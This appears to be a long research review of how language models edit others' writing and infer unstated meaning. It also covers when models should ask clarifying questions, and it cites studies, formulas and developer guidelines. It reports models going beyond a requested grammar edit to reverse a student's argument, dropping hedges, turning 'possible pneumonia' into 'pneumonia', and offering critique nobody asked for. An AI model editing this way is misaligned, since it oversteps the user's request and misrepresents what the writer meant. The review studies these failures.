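|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay" |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count" |
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar" |
| Completion | Finish the essay from its first paragraph |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth |

To measure changes in meaning, they converted each essay into an embedding. If e(d₁) is the embedding of the first draft and e(d₂) that of the revision, the shift is

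s = e(d₂) − e(d₁)

The length of s measures how far the essay moved, and its direction can be compared with those of other essays' shifts. Each embedding has hundreds of numbers, so the researchers reduced the embeddings to the two dimensions that captured the most variation and drew the shifts as arrows.

The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. For general revisions, the models' arrows were longer and mostly pointed the same way, much as different models tend to give similar answers to open-ended requests. The models' arrows ended in a region that contained none of the students' essays. GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude Haiku moved them least.

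A second measure compared how often each word appeared. If P and Q are the word frequencies in the two drafts and M is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The score is zero if the frequencies are identical. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48. The "minimal" revisions averaged at least 0.57 for every model. This is less surprising given that the prompt asked for a rewrite.

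One student's first draft about self-driving cars described a car accident, weighed both sides and ended wary of the technology. The student's own revision argued that society should not popularize the cars. GPT-5 mini's general revision supported their "continued development and careful integration," although it kept the statement that the writer wouldn't buy one. The student changed position too, so a later draft doesn't reliably show what a writer meant in an earlier one. But the student was entitled to do so, and the model was given no indication that the student wanted to endorse the technology.

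### A grammar edit that changed the argument

In another essay, the writer concluded that the country might not be ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku revised the passage for grammar and made these changes:

| Student's draft | Claude Haiku's version | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "lingering tension" | Tension that would "last until production costs are reduced" | Adds a date when the tension ends |
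| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | Reverses the comparison |
| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" | Removes the doubt |
| No condition | "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages" | Adds a condition |

The original two sentences had no grammatical errors to correct. Replacing "perks" and "cons" with "benefits" and "drawbacks" makes the style more formal, and the other changes affect the claim.

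Removing "perhaps" turns a tentative conclusion into a flat statement. The added condition commits the student to a claim they hadn't made, that the cars have advantages worth waiting for. The reversed comparison does the most damage, because the reason now favors the cars while the conclusion still opposes them. The student's two sentences had no grammatical errors, so a grammar edit should have left them unchanged.

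Abdulhai and colleagues don't say whether this prompt included the expert's comments, which might have suggested the point about costs. They also don't report how often grammar edits changed a claim, so the example shows only that it can happen.

GPT-5 mini's grammar edit of the accident essay was less harmful but also went beyond grammar. It made one claim firmer by removing an "I believe," and weakened another by changing a statement that the cars would be electric into "if self-driving cars are electric."

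### Did the meaning change, or only the style?

Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning. If a model made every essay more formal but kept every argument, the essays' embeddings could still all shift in the same direction. Deleting "perhaps" might hardly change an essay's embedding, even though it makes a claim more certain.

Grammar edits shifted the essays only slightly on average. With one embedding model, the shift was about 0.01 when the editing models received only the draft and the instruction. It rose to 0.03 for Gemini and 0.04 for GPT-5 mini when they also received the expert's comments. Those comments covered claims and evidence, so a model that changed the argument may have been following them. With a second embedding model, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini shifted essays by 0.04 to 0.05, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for "minimal" rewrites.

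The paper's evidence therefore doesn't fully support its conclusion that even grammar-only edits significantly alter meaning. The prompt also didn't restrict the models to correcting grammar. The vocabulary findings are more reliable because they don't depend on embeddings. When asked for a general revision, models replaced many more words than the students did. The heavy users' feeling that their essays were less in their own voice is also believable, but these users chose to let a model do much of the writing.

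A third part of the study compared peer reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference. Reviews that a detector attributed to models gave papers an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for reviews attributed to people. The paper's abstract puts the gap at a full point, which doesn't match these averages. The reviews attributed to models also commented less often on clarity. Nobody knows what the reviewers who used models would otherwise have written, so this is weak evidence that models changed the reviewers' opinions.

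### Stronger models and personal stories

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on money and happiness, but later work has tested whether larger models also rewrite too much. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrite 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, once with each of three prompts, for a total of 2,700 rewrites. One prompt was to improve the story and preserve its meaning, another was simply to rewrite it, and the third was to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

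van Nuenen measured 13 features of style, such as contractions, commas and word length. The table gives the average size of the change in Cohen's d, which divides a change by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 is large.

| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve but preserve voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |

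When asked to improve the stories, all three models changed each of the 13 features in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

Asking models to keep the author's voice reduced the average change by 32%, but 85% of the changes still went in the same direction. The instruction was better at stopping models from adding things than from removing them. It roughly halved the effect on emotional words but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%. It could also backfire. In a story about messaging a stranger who seemed unhappy, Claude added "Something inside me shifted," a feeling the writer hadn't described.

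van Nuenen concludes that the rewrites changed form more than content, because their embeddings had an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 with the originals. Random pairs of stories scored 0.22. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same embedding model, MiniLM, to argue that meaning had changed. A high similarity shows that the rewrite is still about the same events, but it doesn't show that every claim survived.

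Some of the changes in style probably affected content too. Words such as "because" became less common, and abstract nouns such as "realization" became more common. Removing "because" from a story may also remove the writer's explanation of why something happened.

The tendency to rewrite too much is therefore not limited to small models, although GPT-5.4 changed much less than the other two. Every prompt invited the models to rewrite, so the study doesn't test whether a strong model leaves the text alone when told to.

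### Tighter instructions

A strict instruction helps a great deal, at least with small open models. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, tested how much of a writer's hostility, politeness and distress survives editing. In their strictest prompt, they asked for corrections to grammar, spelling and punctuation and added, "Do not change anything else."

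People had already rated the original messages. Chen and Chen trained a model to estimate those ratings from the text, then compared how well its estimates matched before and after editing. If the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.40, for example, the message would have kept 50% of the signal. These are the results for hostility:

| Request | Qwen3-14B: text changed | Hostility signal kept | Llama 3.1 8B: text changed | Hostility signal kept |
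|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grammar only | 3% | 100% | 6% | 98% |
| Polish | 10% | 94% | 36% | 42% |
| Polish but keep the tone | 2% | 100% | 37% | 64% |
| Make more professional | 29% | 60% | 63% | 28% |

With the strict prompt, both models kept at least 98% of all six signals tested. When Llama polished messages freely, a mildly dismissive comment and an openly hostile one ended up sounding almost equally calm. Even a reader model retrained on polished messages recovered only 39% of the lost hostility signal, because polishing had removed many of the differences between messages.

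Someone who asks a model to polish an angry email may want calmer wording. But someone writing to their landlord for the fifth time about a broken boiler may have chosen every harsh word deliberately.

The study measured tone, not factual claims, and used models as readers. An edit that changes only 3% of a 100-word message can still delete a "perhaps" or a "not." Even so, the strict request worked far better than asking for the tone to stay the same, an instruction Llama mostly failed to follow.

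### From "may" to "is"

Models often make the mistake of removing a "perhaps" when they reword text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or rewrite them for newspaper readers or patients. GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version sounded more certain. In simple paraphrases of scientific findings, certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of cases. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it.

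The changes can build up with repeated paraphrasing. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased medical sentences, it made 20% of them sound more certain after one round and 40% after five. People often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds, so the judge's individual ratings are debatable, but it matched the average human rating better than a typical human rater did.

Telling models to preserve uncertainty helps only partly. In Du, Lu and Qu's *Possible or Definite?* (2026), three models rewrote clinical notes in plain language for patients. When a condition appeared in the rewrite, the models kept its original level of certainty only 34% to 39% of the time. An instruction to preserve uncertain statements raised this to between 43% and 48%. Most errors turned a qualified statement into a definite one, such as "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia."

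These rates are rough because they come from automatic phrase matching, and writing for patients requires much bigger changes than copyediting does. Failure to recognize doubt doesn't fully explain the models' difficulty, since Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly classified the level of certainty in 78% of short extracts.

### Shorthand and missing context

A revision can also become less precise without making any claim stronger or weaker. People who work with coding agents often complain that the agents' reports use invented labels and assume knowledge the reader doesn't have. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, but similar habits can spoil a revision of someone else's work.

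Suppose a charity's report refers to "members who joined before March and haven't paid this year." A model might shorten this to "the legacy-unpaid group." A reader can't tell from the new phrase which members the report means.

Varying the vocabulary can cause a similar problem. If a contract uses "the deposit," "the advance" and "the initial payment" for the same payment, a reader may think it requires three payments. The rewrites in van Nuenen's study scored 53% higher on one measure of vocabulary diversity. That may make a story livelier, but in technical or legal writing, repeating a word shows that it still refers to the same thing.

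A model may also write as if the reader had followed the whole conversation. If Maya corrects the time of the train in an early draft, the model might write in the final toast that the couple met on the 8:15, "not the 9:15." Maya would understand the correction, but the guests never heard about the 9:15 and would wonder why it was mentioned. Grice's account of conversation depends on both sides sharing the background, and here only Maya and the model share it.

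One possible cause is that the judges that grade a model's answers in training often see the whole conversation, so they have little reason to penalize an answer that makes no sense without it. Another possible cause is that agents write many messages to other agents, which may tolerate labels that confuse people. There is little direct evidence for either explanation. Pasting the finished text into a new chat and asking what is unclear may expose some of these gaps, although different things may confuse a model and a person.

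### Checking the edit

Asking a second model whether a rewrite preserves the meaning is less reliable than it sounds. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made one change to the meaning of each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly" with "exactly," and asked four models whether the meaning was preserved. When nothing else had changed, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages. When another model had also reworded the surrounding sentences, it wrongly approved 60 of 77. In one of its approvals, it detected the change from "often" to "always" but classified it as minor.

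Prompting the judges to check each claim, qualification, negation and statement of frequency helped. With this checklist, DeepSeek approved only one of 78 reworded passages. Gemma 4 31B still approved 19 of 80, down from 61 of 77 without it. The test didn't include faithful rewrites of whole passages, so it doesn't measure how many good revisions the checklist would reject.

Small edits are also easier for the writer to check. If a model changes only 3% of the words in Maya's toast, she can compare every change with her original, but she could easily miss a deleted "perhaps" among the hundreds of changes in a full rewrite.

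## Can models infer what is meant but not said?

Suppose Maya reads a model's draft of her toast and replies, "Some of the jokes are too long." She probably means that the others are fine, although her words would still be true if every joke were too long. The model has to infer this from her words, the context, and what she could have said instead, which is called pragmatic inference. Recent models match people on some tests of it, but they do worse with remarks from natural conversation, and they often describe things in ways that a human partner misunderstands.

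### From "some" to "not all"

The rational speech act model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, treats this inference as a calculation. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out in three layers. A literal listener considers only whether the words are true. A speaker chooses words by predicting how the literal listener would take them. A pragmatic listener infers from the words what such a speaker probably meant.

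Let s be a possible state of the world and u something the speaker could say. P(s) is how likely the state seemed beforehand, and T(u, s) is 1 if u is true in that state and 0 if it is false. Then

literal listener: L₀(s|u) ∝ P(s) · T(u, s)

speaker: S₁(u|s) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(s|u) − C(u)])

pragmatic listener: L₁(s|u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u|s)

C(u) is the effort of saying u, and α measures how strongly the speaker prefers the most useful words. When α = 1 and C(u) = 0 for every u, the speaker chooses each utterance with probability proportional to L₀(s|u).

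Suppose two cases are equally likely: some but not all of the jokes are too long, or all of them are. Maya can say only "some" or "all."

| | Some but not all are too long | All are too long |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief after "some" | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the speaker says "some" | 100% | 33% |
| Pragmatic listener's belief after "some" | 75% | 25% |

"Some" is literally true in both cases, so the literal listener stays at 50/50. If only some jokes are too long, "all" would be false, so the speaker always says "some." If they are all too long, "all" would lead the literal listener to the truth every time and "some" only half the time, so the speaker says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third. The pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives "some but not all" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%. This probability rises if the speaker cares more about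 being informative, reaching about 94% at α = 4.

Frank and Goodman applied the model to a game with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. If the speaker can use only one word and says "blue," the pragmatic listener assigns a 60% probability to the blue square, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle."

### What a listener has to know

The inference depends on which alternatives the listener considers. If Maya could just as easily have said "some but not all," she would say plain "some" a third of the time in either case, and the listener would be back at 50/50. The inference still works in practice because the longer phrase takes more effort, which the model represents with C(u).

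Context matters too. If the pragmatic listener had read the draft and was already 90% sure that every joke was too long, hearing "some" would raise the probability of "some but not all" only from 10% to 25%. The listener would have made the inference but would still think that every joke was probably too long.

The speaker's goal also matters. *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) explains that whether "some" suggests "not all" can depend on the question under discussion. If the model had asked Maya whether all the jokes were too long, "some" would imply that a few were fine. If it had asked whether anything needed cutting, she might not have considered how many. And if she had read only the first page, the model could infer little about the rest from her answer.

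*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that the literal listener has no clear place in Grice's account, and that a speaker who plans for such a listener is naive rather than pragmatic. This criticism is fair if the theory is meant to describe how people think. It matters less for testing language models, because the calculation can indicate what a sensible listener should conclude even if nobody reasons that way. A language model might have learned how people use "some" from millions of examples, without comparing it with "all."

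### The first benchmarks

In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested models on 600 short exchanges in which the reply implied yes or no. For example, Esther asks, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan replies, "I have to work." For most models, the researchers checked whether the text was more probable when it ended "which means no" than when it ended "which means yes."

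Models trained only to predict text scored around 60%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 scored about 82%, and people averaged 86%. GPT-4 reached the human level when prompted to reason step by step. The best models had all been trained on examples with individually written instructions, so this kind of post-training may have helped, but OpenAI hadn't published its exact methods.

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) covered seven kinds of unstated or non-literal meaning. The largest models were highly accurate and, like people, tended to choose the literal meaning when they were wrong. They had more trouble when the meaning depended on someone breaking a social expectation.

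### Conventional phrases and real conversations

Newer models do very well when the implication follows from a common word or a familiar pattern. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, compared models up to GPT-5.4 with people on 271 examples:

| Source of the implication | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" used to imply "not all" | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B) |
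| Causal links in news articles | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Two-line conversations from earlier datasets | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 with reasoning) |
| Recorded telephone conversations | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The perfect score for "some" is weak evidence that models can infer what a speaker means. For example, "Some places nail them for tax" implies that not all places do, but that is probably true whatever the speaker said. When the researchers removed the sentence and asked only whether the implied claim was true, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got every example right.

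In one of the telephone conversations, a speaker says, "We're close to the golf course," implying that they play golf near home. Among the largest and newest models of each type, only Llama 3.3 70B did better than chance on these conversations. But the scoring favored people. A person passed by rating the implied claim above their own average rating, while a model had to rate it more likely true than false. Since the right answer was always "true," a model that tended not to endorse unstated claims could score below 50% even if it detected the implication. The test also included only 50 of these conversations.

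Speakers can also withdraw an implication. For example, Bo offers to help, and Aya answers, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks," which implies that Bo could do it. She then withdraws the implication by adding that Cai must have managed by now. In 72% of the telephone conversations, people both recognized the implication and became less confident in it after the withdrawal. The best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, did both in 40%.

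GPT-5.4 kept its original view 96% of the time after an irrelevant remark, but updated correctly only 32% of the time after a remark that supported or undermined that view. The score for supporting remarks is probably too low because the researchers estimated GPT-5.4's confidence from ten sampled answers. If all ten already agreed with the implied claim, further support couldn't raise the estimate.

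### More thinking can make a model more literal

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user can often choose how much. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models made fewer pragmatic inferences from "some" and "or" when they reasoned more. This is the opposite of what we would expect if pragmatic inference took effort. The researchers gave models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believed that not all boys play.

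With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B was 51 percentage points less likely to take "some" to imply "not all" and 47 points less likely to take "or" to imply "not both." For GPT-5, the rates were 21 and 19 points lower at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort. Of 40 open models, 30 read at least one of the two words more literally with reasoning on.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were exceptions. Reasoning made DeepSeek 9 points more likely to draw the inference from "some" and made Sonnet 21 points more likely, but Sonnet became slightly less likely to draw it when the question had three possible answers.

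To find where the interpretation changed, Kou and colleagues cut off each model's reasoning at various points and made the model answer immediately. Qwen3-8B drew the "not all" inference 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens of reasoning, and 1% after its full reasoning. Its reasoning seems to have considered the everyday meaning first and then rejected it.

Reasoning had a different effect when the meaning depended on the situation, raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers and by 10.7 points on figurative language. A plausible explanation is that models treat "some" and "or" as a logic exercise, especially in isolated sentences with nothing at stake. Neither reading of "Some boys play" is strictly wrong, so a shift toward the literal one isn't a loss of accuracy in the usual sense. But if Maya writes, "Use the train story or the bakery story,"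 she probably doesn't want both.

When Qwen3-8B answered from the first 128 tokens of its reasoning, its score on one set of these questions rose from 1% to 21%. That is still low, and the method works only if something first identifies which questions need it.

### When the model is the speaker

A listener only has to interpret words, while a speaker has to choose them with a particular listener in mind. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested both roles with a party game. The speaker sees a scale, such as hot (0) to cold (100), and a number on it that the listener can't see, then gives a short clue. When the number was 70, one person's clue was "early winter," and other people guessed 76 on average.

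The largest models guessed the hidden number from clues almost as accurately as people did, though their guesses were more tightly clustered. Qwen3 32B was worse than people at writing clues. People missed the number by an average of 15.5 points with its clues and 9.0 with clues written by people. The human clues had an advantage because the researchers had picked the best of several for each number.

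They then applied the rational speech act model. Qwen3 32B proposed 32 clues, estimated how a listener would interpret each one, and favored the clues most likely to lead to the right number. When it also reasoned step by step, human listeners' average miss fell to 11.6, though they still did better with clues written by people. When Qwen3 32B was the listener, its average miss was 6.8 with its own clues and 9.9 with human clues.

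Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, also found that many of the 14 models they tested were better at judging whether a response was appropriate than at producing one. Part of the difference comes from the test. One task used questions with false assumptions, like "How old is the current king of France?", where a good answer should point out that France has no king. The judging model was told the false assumption, while the answering model had to spot it unaided.

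### Reference games with people

In a reference game, one player describes a picture and the other has to pick it out from a set. People get better at this as they play together, starting with long descriptions and soon settling on a short name that both understand.

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe ten abstract figures to each other over 50 turns. The players swapped roles after each turn and learned whether the choice had been right.

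| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | Down to about 30 |

GPT-5 could clearly learn from the game, since two copies of it ended up more accurate than two people. But the copies used long geometric descriptions, while people preferred comparisons such as "the ice skater." Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use comparisons and keep shortening its descriptions. Its games with people improved and its descriptions became about as short as those in human pairs, but accuracy remained well below the human level, so style was only part of the problem. The two copies may have succeeded because they interpreted the figures the same way, an advantage that a person and a model don't have.

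In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had partners freely discuss pictures of 12 baskets over four rounds. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points per round. Even two copies of GPT-5.2 got worse, from 92% to 77%.

Some of this decline occurred because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which has little to do with pragmatics. The model also had reasoning turned off. In follow-up games between two copies with reasoning on, accuracy in the last round was between 92% and 100%, though there were at most two games per setting. The models still kept repeating long descriptions in those games. The reasoning setting may help explain why Jones and colleagues, who used GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, found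 improvement where Zeng and colleagues found decline.

*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trained a model by having it describe objects to simulated listeners, which estimated where a person would look as the description unfolded. The model's descriptions shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0 while its success with real people rose from 75.2% to 80.0%, so the extra words evidently hadn't been helping its listeners.

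### Reading intent inside the model

A model that responds badly to an unstated wish may have missed it, or may have detected it but not acted on it. These two cases are hard to tell apart with behavioral tests. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly asks whether models have pragmatic ability or only appear to have it under certain test conditions.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked inside the model for a representation of what the user wants. In each pair of messages, someone shares something they made and ends with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the preceding clause differs. One person wants recognition and says, "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one," while the other wants critique and says, "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish."

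Like Pecher and colleagues, Kwon trained simple classifiers, or probes, on the numbers inside a model's layers. Each probe used the hidden state h, the numbers in one layer just before the model began its reply, to predict the person's wish:

P(wants critique | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The probe learns only the weights w and the constant b, so it can succeed only if the information is present in a simple form. There were 60 objects and eight wordings of each wish. The probe trained on seven wordings and then classified messages that used the eighth.

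In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was right 74% of the time at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24. A classifier that used only the words in the messages scored 48%, about the same as guessing. The probe also reached 100% in five other models, covering four families in all, and 99% in two models before post-training.

The probe could still have used a shortcut despite the identical endings, because a hidden state at the end of a message also carries information about earlier words. For example, it might have detected whether the person had given an instruction. Kwon therefore wrote versions in which both people gave an instruction, either to celebrate with them or to be blunt. The probe's best accuracy was still at least 96% in each of the four models tested, compared with 69% from the words alone.

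In another test, the messages implied the wish without stating it, for example by describing a birdhouse as "a birthday present for my mom" or "going in my portfolio." Probes identified the likely wish 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% from the words alone. This is the best evidence that the models inferred something. The probes might still have relied on warmth, so Kwon also trained probes on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones. Accuracy was 83% in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% in Llama 3.1 8B, so the signal partly depends on context.

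### Knowing the wish and acting on it

The models' replies were less consistent than the probes. This table shows how often they respected a wish for recognition by not offering feedback:

| Model | By default | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

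Three of the six often offered feedback that nobody had requested, although the probe could read the wish perfectly in all of them. Kwon then tried steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the hidden state while the model writes:

h′ = h + c · m · v

In this formula, v is the direction that the probe's weights associate with wanting recognition, m is the average size of the hidden states, and c sets the dose. In Qwen2.5-3B, respect for the wish rose from 65% to 82% at half dose and to 98% at full dose. Larger doses made the text incoherent.

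Three people, one of them Kwon, rated a sample of replies without knowing which came from the steered model. Their majority verdicts rose from 71% to 100%, so the increase isn't just an artifact of automatic scoring. The increase also held for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B when Kwon chose the layer and dose using half of the objects and tested them on the other half.

The evidence that steering acted specifically on the wish is weaker. Kwon compared the effect with that of 48 random directions of the same size, using 24 messages. Steering Qwen2.5-3B toward critique instead of recognition changed the number of replies with feedback by 14, while the largest change from a random direction was 13. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 16 and 15.

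Steering toward recognition also suppressed feedback that people had asked for. On messages that requested critique, the share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% in the two smaller Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. Steering may have made the models treat everyone as wanting recognition, or it may have mostly discouraged feedback. Kwon favors the first explanation because the direction representing the user's wish had little in common with a direction fitted to the feedback itself (a cosine of 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means identical), though this evidence doesn't settle the question.

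Explicitly telling Qwen2.5-3B about the person's wish worked nearly as well as steering, raising the rate at which the model respected that wish to 93%. But a vague instruction to pay attention to intent can make matters worse. Telling the model to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the rate from 65% to 45%, apparently because the model treated this as encouragement to help.

Kwon, the study's only author, tested mainly one contrast. In a second contrast, between people who wanted support and people who wanted solutions, probes could detect which they wanted 71% to 86% of the time, but steering did no better than steering in random directions. The six models date from 2024 or earlier. Kwon also probed the larger Qwen2.5-32B, which already respected the user's wish 78% of the time. Outside researchers can't read the hidden states of the largest commercial models, so they can't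 check whether the finding applies to those models.

### Inferring an intention from text

Why would a program trained to predict text represent what people want? Jiang (2023), in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, starts from how people write. A writer first has an intention i, with probability P(i), and then produces a message x, with probability P(x|i). A reader can work backwards with Bayes' rule:

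P(i|x) ∝ P(i) · P(x|i)

This has the same form as the pragmatic listener's calculation. The rational speech act model derives the speaker's behavior from a set of alternatives, while a language model can learn it from what people write. If people rarely write "some" when they mean "all," a model that predicts text well will reflect that.

Jiang calls a message ε-ambiguous if the true intention i₀ has a probability of at least 1 − ε given the message. Take ε to be exactly the probability of all the other intentions together. For a perfect model of text, the earlier mixture over possible intentions then splits into two parts:

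P(y|x) = (1 − ε) · P(y|x, i₀) + ε · P(y|x, other intentions)

The model's probability for y therefore differs from the ideal, P(y|x, i₀), by at most ε. If a prompt is 5% ambiguous, the probability of any reply is within 5 percentage points of what it would be if the intention were certain.

The account also explains why examples and extra details help. According to Jiang, two independent messages with ambiguities ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined ambiguity of ε₁ε₂. This is only approximately right. With two equally likely intentions and ambiguities of 0.2 and 0.3, Bayes' rule gives about 0.10 instead of 0.06. Still, two fairly unclear messages can together make an intention much clearer. Repeating the same message adds nothing, because the messages have to be independent.

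Kwon's finding that models represent a person's wish before post-training fits this account. But the same study also shows that a model can represent a wish for recognition and offer critique anyway. The account doesn't explain this, because for a perfect predictor of text, inferring an intention and responding to it are parts of one calculation. Post-training could create such a gap by rewarding feedback in general, but Jiang's result covers only ideal text prediction.

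Jiang also assumes that every message expresses a single definite intention, which isn't true of users who are still deciding what they want. The guarantee is useful only when ε is small. If someone who types "Write me a wedding toast" has a 1% chance of wanting what Maya wants, ε is 0.99, and the limit allows almost any reply.

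## When should a model ask instead of assuming, and do models do so?

When a request leaves something out, a model can ask the user about it or act on its best guess. Suppose the guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs the user L, and a question costs c. Guessing then costs (1 − p) · L on average. If the user's answer would settle the matter, the model should ask when

(1 − p) · L > c

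Suppose a wrong guess wastes L = 10 minutes and answering a question takes c = 2 minutes. If the model's guess has a probability p = 0.7 of being right, guessing wastes 3 minutes on average, so the model should ask. If p = 0.9, guessing wastes 1 minute on average, so the model should go ahead. The break-even point is p = 1 − c/L, which is 0.8 here.

A model can also guess and tell the user what it assumed. Suppose reading the assumption takes 0.2 minutes and helps the user catch a mistake sooner, which cuts the cost of a wrong guess from 10 minutes to 4. These are the average costs in minutes:

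| Chance that the guess is right | Guess silently | Guess and state the assumption | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 7.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

With these invented numbers, stating an assumption is best when the guess is fairly likely to be right, and asking is best when the guess is probably wrong. Models usually guess without saying so, which is best only if the guess has more than about a 97% chance of being right.

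If Maya types "Write me a wedding toast," the model has almost no chance of guessing that she wants to thank Tom. That alone isn't enough reason to ask, because if she can read and reject a draft in a minute, a wrong guess is less trouble for her than a question. But drafting first may cause other problems, since models tend to do worse when details arrive over several turns, partly because they build on their first guesses.

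### When the simple rule isn't enough

Some mistakes are permanent, which can make L very large. If an agent deletes files that the user needs five hours to recreate, L is 300 minutes. With c = 2, the agent should ask even if it is 99% sure, because 1% of 300 minutes is 3 minutes, which is more than c. It could also reduce L by moving the files to another folder instead of deleting them.

A question may also fail to settle the matter. Let r be the chance that it succeeds. If it fails, the model still has to guess, so asking costs c + (1 − r) · (1 − p) · L on average. The model should therefore ask when

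r · (1 − p) · L > c

In the example with p = 0.7, the question has to succeed more than two-thirds of the time to be worth asking. A generic "Can you tell me more?" might not succeed that often. Even a good question can fail if the user hasn't decided, like the person in *DiscoverLLM* who couldn't say what tone they wanted. A draft may help that person more than a question would.

The hardest problem is that the model's estimate of p may be wrong. If it assigns 95% probability to a guess that is right only 60% of the time, it will estimate that guessing wastes half a minute on average, when the true average is 4 minutes. Sampling several answers won't reliably expose the error, because semantic collapse can make a model produce the same wrong reading every time. The model may also lack the information to estimate L. A misread date does little harm in a private note and a lot in an invitation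 to 200 people, and the prompt may not indicate which one the user is writing.

### What developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026) gives two examples to explain Anthropic's instruction to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving one word may be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so substantive edits would be too liberal. Several of the essay edits that Abdulhai and colleagues collected made changes at least that substantive.

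The constitution tells Claude to ask when there is "genuine ambiguity." It also lists faults to avoid, including asking more questions than necessary on simple agentic tasks, refusing reasonable requests, and adding needless warnings.

OpenAI (2025) comes closer to stating the rule above. Its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against "the inconvenience of asking the user." A model should first try to fill the gap from context or a trusted source. After that, it should usually attempt the task and mention what else would help, unless a wrong assumption would be too costly or the request is too unclear. The document gives examples:

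| Request | What OpenAI wants the model to do |
|---|---|
| Help write a Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories |
| Name popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if the user meant another |
| List the Giants' roster | Ask which team, unless the model already knows that the user is a fan of one |
| Translate Python code, with only JavaScript as output | Write the code and state the assumed environment in a comment |
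| Delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from unread newsletters | Offer to archive the emails and show the list of newsletters first |

The Valentine's card example is very close to Maya's request. In it, OpenAI marks a generic card about "the journey we've embarked upon together" as wrong. The Rochester and Giants questions both contain an ambiguous name, but OpenAI treats them differently, presumably because one Rochester is a much safer guess than any of the three teams. OpenAI doesn't say how safe a guess has to be.

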